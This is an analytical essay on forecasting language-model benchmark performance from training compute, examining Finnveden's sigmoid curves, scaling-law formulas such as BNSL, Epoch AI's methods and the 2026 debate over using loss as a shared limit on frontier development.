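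At least the estimate of GPT-4's compute does not depend on the model's test scores. Epoch AI estimates compute for many other models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, from their benchmark results. Plotting those models against Finnveden's curves would be circular, and Epoch AI advises in its guide against using such estimates to study how benchmarks relate to compute.

Finnveden's assumption about GPT-4's efficiency is harder to defend. About six weeks after his post, Patel and Wong (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters but is sparse, meaning that it uses only some of them for each token. GPT-3, PaLM and the Chinchilla models are dense, so they use all of theirs. Developers choose sparse designs partly to get better results from the same compute, which would put GPT-4 further right on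 the axis and make its scores less impressive for its position. Patel and Wong also argue that it makes sense to make a widely used model smaller and train it on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If OpenAI did that, GPT-4 belongs further left.

### Why "on trend" was slightly disappointing

Finnveden had expected GPT-4 to do better than a standard model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, such as better architectures and cleaner data. OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-4, or trained it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The curves account for neither, so he thought an average score that fell on the curve might really be slightly below trend. He had made the same point about PaLM in 2022, since GPT-3 was almost two years old by then and PaLM's developers reported some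 improvements.

The expected gain can be estimated roughly. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, says in Filan's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about a factor of 3 per year. At that rate, GPT-4, which came out nearly three years after GPT-3, would be comparable to a GPT-3-style model with about 20 times GPT-4's compute. Part of that progress is the switch to Chinchilla proportions, which Finnveden's new axis already credits and which Gundlach and colleagues put at a factor of 3.7. That leaves a factor of about 6, or 0.8 orders of magnitude.

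A shift of that size should be visible on a graph if the compute figures are accurate, but GPT-4's may not be. If GPT-4 was trained with a sixth of the compute Epoch AI estimated, it would be as far above the curve as Finnveden expected, and an error that large is well within the "speculative" range. His reading of GPT-4 as slightly under trend is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak.

Epoch AI faces the same problem when it infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits a sigmoid to each benchmark, reads off the compute that matches a model's score, and takes the median over all available benchmarks. To limit the effect of better algorithms, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because that model came out later than the others, so the method would overestimate its compute.

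Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating that compute from their benchmark scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. DeepSeek-V2, a sparse model, used 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but scored as if it had used 4.6 × 10²⁴. These curves use newer models and different benchmarks from Finnveden's, so the error does not apply exactly to his. Still, it suggests that this kind of curve can place a single model only to within about a factor of 2 or 3.

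### How an average can fit while its parts miss

In all three checks, the average was close to the curve, but several of its components were not. Averaging produces this pattern when the misses are unrelated. If each of 11 categories missed by about 10 points in a random direction, their average would typically miss by 10/√11, or about 3 points. With four benchmarks, it would typically miss by about 5.

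In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), Alyssa Vance found that progress on individual tasks was even less regular than Finnveden's graphs suggest. Vance used published scores from models of three sizes to test whether the tasks that improved most between the small and medium models also improved most between the medium and large ones. For PaLM, the sizes were 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and the tasks came from BIG-bench, a large, varied collection of language tests. The R² was 0.04, so tasks' first gains accounted for only 4% of the variation in their second gains. Results were similar for two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and for MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects.

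Vance had expected some tasks to be easy and improve quickly at both steps, while others would be hard. Improvements at the two steps would then be positively correlated, but the data showed almost no correlation.

Several commenters blamed noise. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so the score of a model that knows half the answers will be off by about 5 percentage points just because of which questions were chosen. Another commenter objected that dozens of tasks were not dozens of independent observations, because every task in a comparison used the same few models. This commenter thought it reasonable, "albeit highly noisy", to plot normalised performance across many tasks against loss for many models, which is close to what Finnveden did.

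Vance replied that noise alone would give a negative correlation, not zero. The medium model's score is used to calculate both gains, so a lucky result makes the first gain look larger and the second smaller. If scores were only independent noise of equal size, the correlation would be −0.5. The correlation was negative among the smallest Gopher models, which scored close to chance. Another commenter answered that a correlation near zero therefore implies some real regularity, just enough to offset the noise. Vance thought it unlikely that the two would cancel so exactly in every dataset.

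Other replies suggested that performance on each task follows an S-curve, with different tasks rising at different scales. On this account, a model is either guessing at a task, improving quickly or near its maximum, and one gain predicts the next only if the medium model is on the steep part of the curve. Gopher's two largest versions differ by a factor of 40 in parameters. If most tasks go from guessing to near-maximum within a step of about that size, the medium model would be on the steep part for few of them, and the correlation between successive gains would be close to zero even without noise.

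This explanation is plausible but incomplete. One commenter tried to work out the correlation mathematically and found that it could be positive or negative, depending on where and how steeply the curves rise. The commenter lost confidence that it would be so close to zero. Vance repeated the Gopher analysis on a logarithmic scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, to allow for scores levelling off, and still found no correlation. However, a commenter saw a positive correlation in PaLM's results, especially on such a scale.

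The average of many tasks can be predictable even if their individual S-curves are not. Suppose 12 tasks each go from guessing to near-perfect within one order of magnitude of compute, and their starting points are spread evenly over six orders of magnitude. About two tasks then improve in each order of magnitude, which raises the average fairly steadily, by about 17 points each time. A forecaster could extend that average without knowing which tasks will improve next. Vance's finding therefore does not contradict Finnveden's, although it is a reason not to read much into the curve for any one category.

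Errors that affect every task in the same direction do not average out. If the estimate of GPT-4's compute is wrong, all four of its scores are in the wrong place on the graph, and adding the other benchmarks would not correct that. Better algorithms could also have raised most of GPT-4's scores without moving the average above the trend, if its compute was overestimated.

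## What the curves can and cannot forecast

Finnveden used PaLM-2 and GPT-4 to test his curves up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. His average curve reaches 90% at 25 times that compute, so that forecast depends on the curve's shape beyond the data.

### Extending a fitted curve

In the comments on the 2023 post, a reader objected that sigmoids extrapolate inaccurately and recommended a formula from a paper the reader had co-written. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly end to end. With a single join, or break, their formula (BNSL for short) is

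y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here x is compute, or anything else a developer scales up, and y is a measure such as the error rate. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, and b sets the height of the curve. On logarithmic axes, the curve falls with slope c₀ before the break at d and slope c₀ + c₁ after it. The constant f sets how gradual the bend is.

Finnveden's sigmoid has only two adjustable constants, its position and its steepness. It is also symmetric, so how quickly small models improve on guessing determines how quickly large models approach the maximum, whereas BNSL allows these rates to differ.

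Finnveden replied that his points were too noisy for him to extend a line through the last few. He suggested fitting a power law only to scores above about 50%. He understood the objection to be that early gains may be weak evidence of how scores finally approach the maximum, and he found that plausible.

Caballero and colleagues compared BNSL with four earlier formulas. BNSL extrapolated best on 69% of the image classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. None of the four was a plain sigmoid, but one becomes a sigmoid in log compute when one of its exponents is set to 1. That more flexible formula extrapolated best on 14% of the image tasks and none of the language tasks. This result does not settle whether a plain sigmoid suits Finnveden's forecasts, because a formula with more constants can extrapolate worse than a simpler version of itself when the data points are few and noisy.

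BNSL had less of an advantage in later work. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) predicted test scores from loss with both BNSL and a logistic curve (a sigmoid). The logistic curve had the smaller average error on six of the ten tests they list separately, and BNSL on the other four.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran a controlled test at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 12 benchmarks. They fitted curves to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. Their own formula skips loss altogether:

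−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the score rescaled so that guessing gives 0, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. They compared this formula with BNSL and with two-stage extrapolation, which predicts loss from compute and then scores from loss, as Finnveden did.

| Method | Mean relative error |
|---|---|
| Power law, directly from compute | 2.0% |
| BNSL, directly from compute | 2.7% |
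| Two-stage, with a logistic curve | 6.4% |
| Two-stage, with a straight line | 6.7% |

A relative error of 6.4% on a score of 80% is about 5 percentage points. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage methods' larger errors to compounding, since a mistake in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. On the challenge set of ARC, a school science test, the two-stage logistic curve fitted the smaller models' scores better than BNSL did but predicted the larger models' scores less accurately.

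The power law's lead over BNSL is less certain. Each method was more accurate on six of the individual benchmarks, and their average errors across those benchmarks were larger, at 4.7% and 5.0%. Krajewski and colleagues also left out scores within 5 points of guessing because they were too erratic to help the fit, which supports Finnveden's suspicion about early gains.

All of these errors come from an easier problem than Finnveden's. Krajewski and colleagues knew each model's compute exactly and used one training recipe, one mix of data and, for this comparison, 20 tokens per parameter. Their largest run used about an eighth of GPT-3's compute. Finnveden compared models from different companies, using estimated or leaked compute figures, and extended his curve to about 700 times PaLM's Chinchilla-equivalent compute.

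Changes in training can greatly affect benchmark scores. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, a collection of web text, the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics. Hu and colleagues found that logistic and BNSL errors were about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar models. They had given both methods the models' true losses, so the extra error came entirely from predicting scores from loss. Finnveden's forecasts make that step by assuming that loss is a good proxy for test performance.

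The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how far it extrapolates. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used small models from the Pythia family to predict how often the largest one would solve school mathematics problems. Forecasts from compute were useful only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target. When they instead predicted success from the probability that models assigned to a correct worked solution, the fitted constants stayed stable over about five orders of magnitude, but the final predictions were about as accurate as those from compute.

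Two orders of magnitude is a rough guide, since it comes from one model family and one kind of test. Finnveden's 90% point is 2.9 orders of magnitude beyond PaLM, the largest model in the fit, but 1.4 beyond GPT-4, whose four scores fell on the curve on average. Extrapolating to that point is reasonable if GPT-4 counts as support for the curve. The 2020 forecast was 5 to 6 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3, far outside the two-order range.

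### How far away 90% and 95% were

Finnveden estimated from the graph with only GPT-3 and PaLM that 90% was about 1 order of magnitude of compute away and 95% about 3. These distances make the most sense if measured from GPT-4, which puts the 90% point (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) 1.4 orders of magnitude away and the 95% point at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Going from 90% to 95% would take 40 to 100 times as much compute, depending on how his figures are rounded.

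The new 90% point is close to his 2020 minimum of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for near-optimal scores, while the 95% point falls just below his old central range of 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. How much the forecast changed therefore depends on which score counts as "near-optimal", a term he had not defined numerically.

Turning either reading into a date also requires predicting how much developers will spend and how quickly hardware will improve. The necessary compute arrived fairly soon. By Lee's December 2025 estimate, the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size, which together come to over 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

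It is harder to check whether a model trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would reach 90%. A fair test needs a reliable compute figure near that level and few-shot scores in all 11 categories from a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. No developer appears to have published both for the same model. The 1-order reading therefore remains untested, as does the 3-order reading, which concerns far larger models.

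Scores from finished models are a poor substitute for scores from base models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of models from many developers. Base models did almost as well as the best further-trained models on a knowledge test, but much worse on mathematics and on following instructions. A finished model could therefore pass Finnveden's 90% mark because of its further training, even if his curve for base models was too optimistic.

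Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the relation between compute and scores changes over time. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the best models at each level of compute, so that 98% of models fell on or below it. They then checked the curve against models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of these models on or below it stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics, later models kept scoring above the curve.

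This supports using sigmoids to describe what the best models can achieve with a given amount of compute. It does not test Finnveden's extrapolation, because Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only where their compute overlapped. Their mathematics result also shows that better training methods can make a curve outdated. Another commenter on the 2023 post had warned that models trained on images and video as well as text might need more compute for the same language skills.

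Faulty test questions also make it less clear when a model has reached a milestone. On WinoGrande, a normalised score of 90% means 94.1% correct if the maximum achievable accuracy is 99%, but 89.6% if it is 94%. A model with 92% correct would therefore pass the milestone only under the lower maximum. At 95%, wrong answer keys could easily affect scores more than the remaining differences between models.

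Finnveden had already recommended harder benchmarks in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, because tests that models have almost solved provide little further information about them.

### From test scores to useful work

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* Finnveden judged that a model with near-optimal scores could quite easily be adapted to many tasks made up of short steps:

- customer service and telemarketing
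- a personal assistant's work, such as scheduling and booking
- a research assistant's work, such as copy-editing, finding citations, summarising papers and writing routine code

He thought putting such systems into use might still take years. If running a model became at least ten times cheaper, it would cost less than 1 cent per word, while freelance writers typically charge 3 to 30 cents.

Finnveden did not think that mastering these benchmarks would be enough to automate most economic activity. None of them tests the limits of human ability, so even a perfect score is not direct evidence of superhuman skill. He also did not think they gave much direct evidence about long-term planning or original scientific ideas. His best guess was that a model that had mastered them would still be much worse than people at many important tasks, but he thought it was worth preparing for the possibility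 that "some simple variation would be very capable".

He also used the scores to check Cotra's estimate based on the size of the brain. Her model includes a task's horizon length, the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change to a system's behaviour helped. For predicting text, that is one token, or about a quarter of a second of human reading. A seven-hour horizon is about 100,000 times longer, and each training example takes correspondingly more compute.

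In Cotra's model, a system needs about the same number of parameters to match people at short and long tasks, and only the training compute differs. Finnveden could therefore treat near-optimal benchmark scores as a rough sign of human-level ability at the shortest tasks, and use the number of parameters needed to reach those scores as an estimate for longer tasks too. He expected this to understate the difficulty somewhat, since the benchmarks cover few of the short tasks people can do. On the other hand, researchers might find a more efficient approach than scaling up GPT-3. His estimate was close to Cotra's median, which he took as some evidence that her median was roughly right.

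The Chinchilla law weakens that agreement. On the old axis, the 90% point corresponds to a model with roughly 70 trillion parameters. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, it corresponds to about 2 trillion. That is still inside Cotra's 80% range of 300 billion to 10¹⁸ parameters, but no longer near the middle.

By late 2026, AI could do much more than the short tasks on Finnveden's list. Models have resolved open problems in mathematics, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports. Finnveden thought his benchmarks gave little evidence about that kind of original work. People still do most economic work, so his doubt about wider automation has held up so far.

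Neither outcome is a clean test of his claims, because his forecast covered only scaling. Developers now follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and teaches it to solve science problems and write code. This fits his remark about a simple variation quite well, but his curves gave no way to predict when it would arrive or how much it would improve performance.

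### Comparing models after the tests are solved

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with saturation by combining easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, then choose the values that best reproduce the known scores:

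score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models can be compared even if they were scored on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so their formula predicts a WinoGrande score of 83%, compared with its actual 87.5%. For GPT-5, with an estimated capability of 2.65, the formula predicts 93%. The gap between the two predictions looks modest because WinoGrande is nearly solved. They also relate capability to the length of software and reasoning tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. By that estimate, GPT-4 can complete tasks of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 tasks of about 3 hours.

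Forecasters can extend this scale over time without running into a maximum score. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. However, a single number cannot capture a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Difficulty estimates for the newest tests are also uncertain, since few models score well on them yet.

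A dispute about loss itself began in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers' models. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it contains the same information. Pachocki also published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief, the loss fell from about 0.99 to about 0.76, the level at which models began resolving open mathematical problems. This is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

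Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they were better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for limits on superintelligence, with safeguards before each step up.

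Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer at Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after text prediction. He sees three problems with using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises:

- Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning.
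- Developers can change the figure by adjusting how they train models or format the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

His figures support the first objection. The table lists them alongside the capability estimates from Ho and colleagues, who tested o1 and o3 at their high settings.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index | Capability in Ho and colleagues |
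|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is much more capable because OpenAI trained it to reason with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks below both reasoning models. Of the two models without reasoning training, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and is more capable. This fits Finnveden's assumption, which he applied only to models trained to predict text.

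Loss still has an advantage over compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Finnveden had to guess how efficiently OpenAI trained GPT-4, and a measured loss would have made that guess unnecessary.

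He could have used such a loss only if OpenAI had measured it on the same text as GPT-3's loss. The companies' new figures have the same limitation because each developer tests on its own code. Outsiders can compare how quickly the losses fall, but not the losses themselves.
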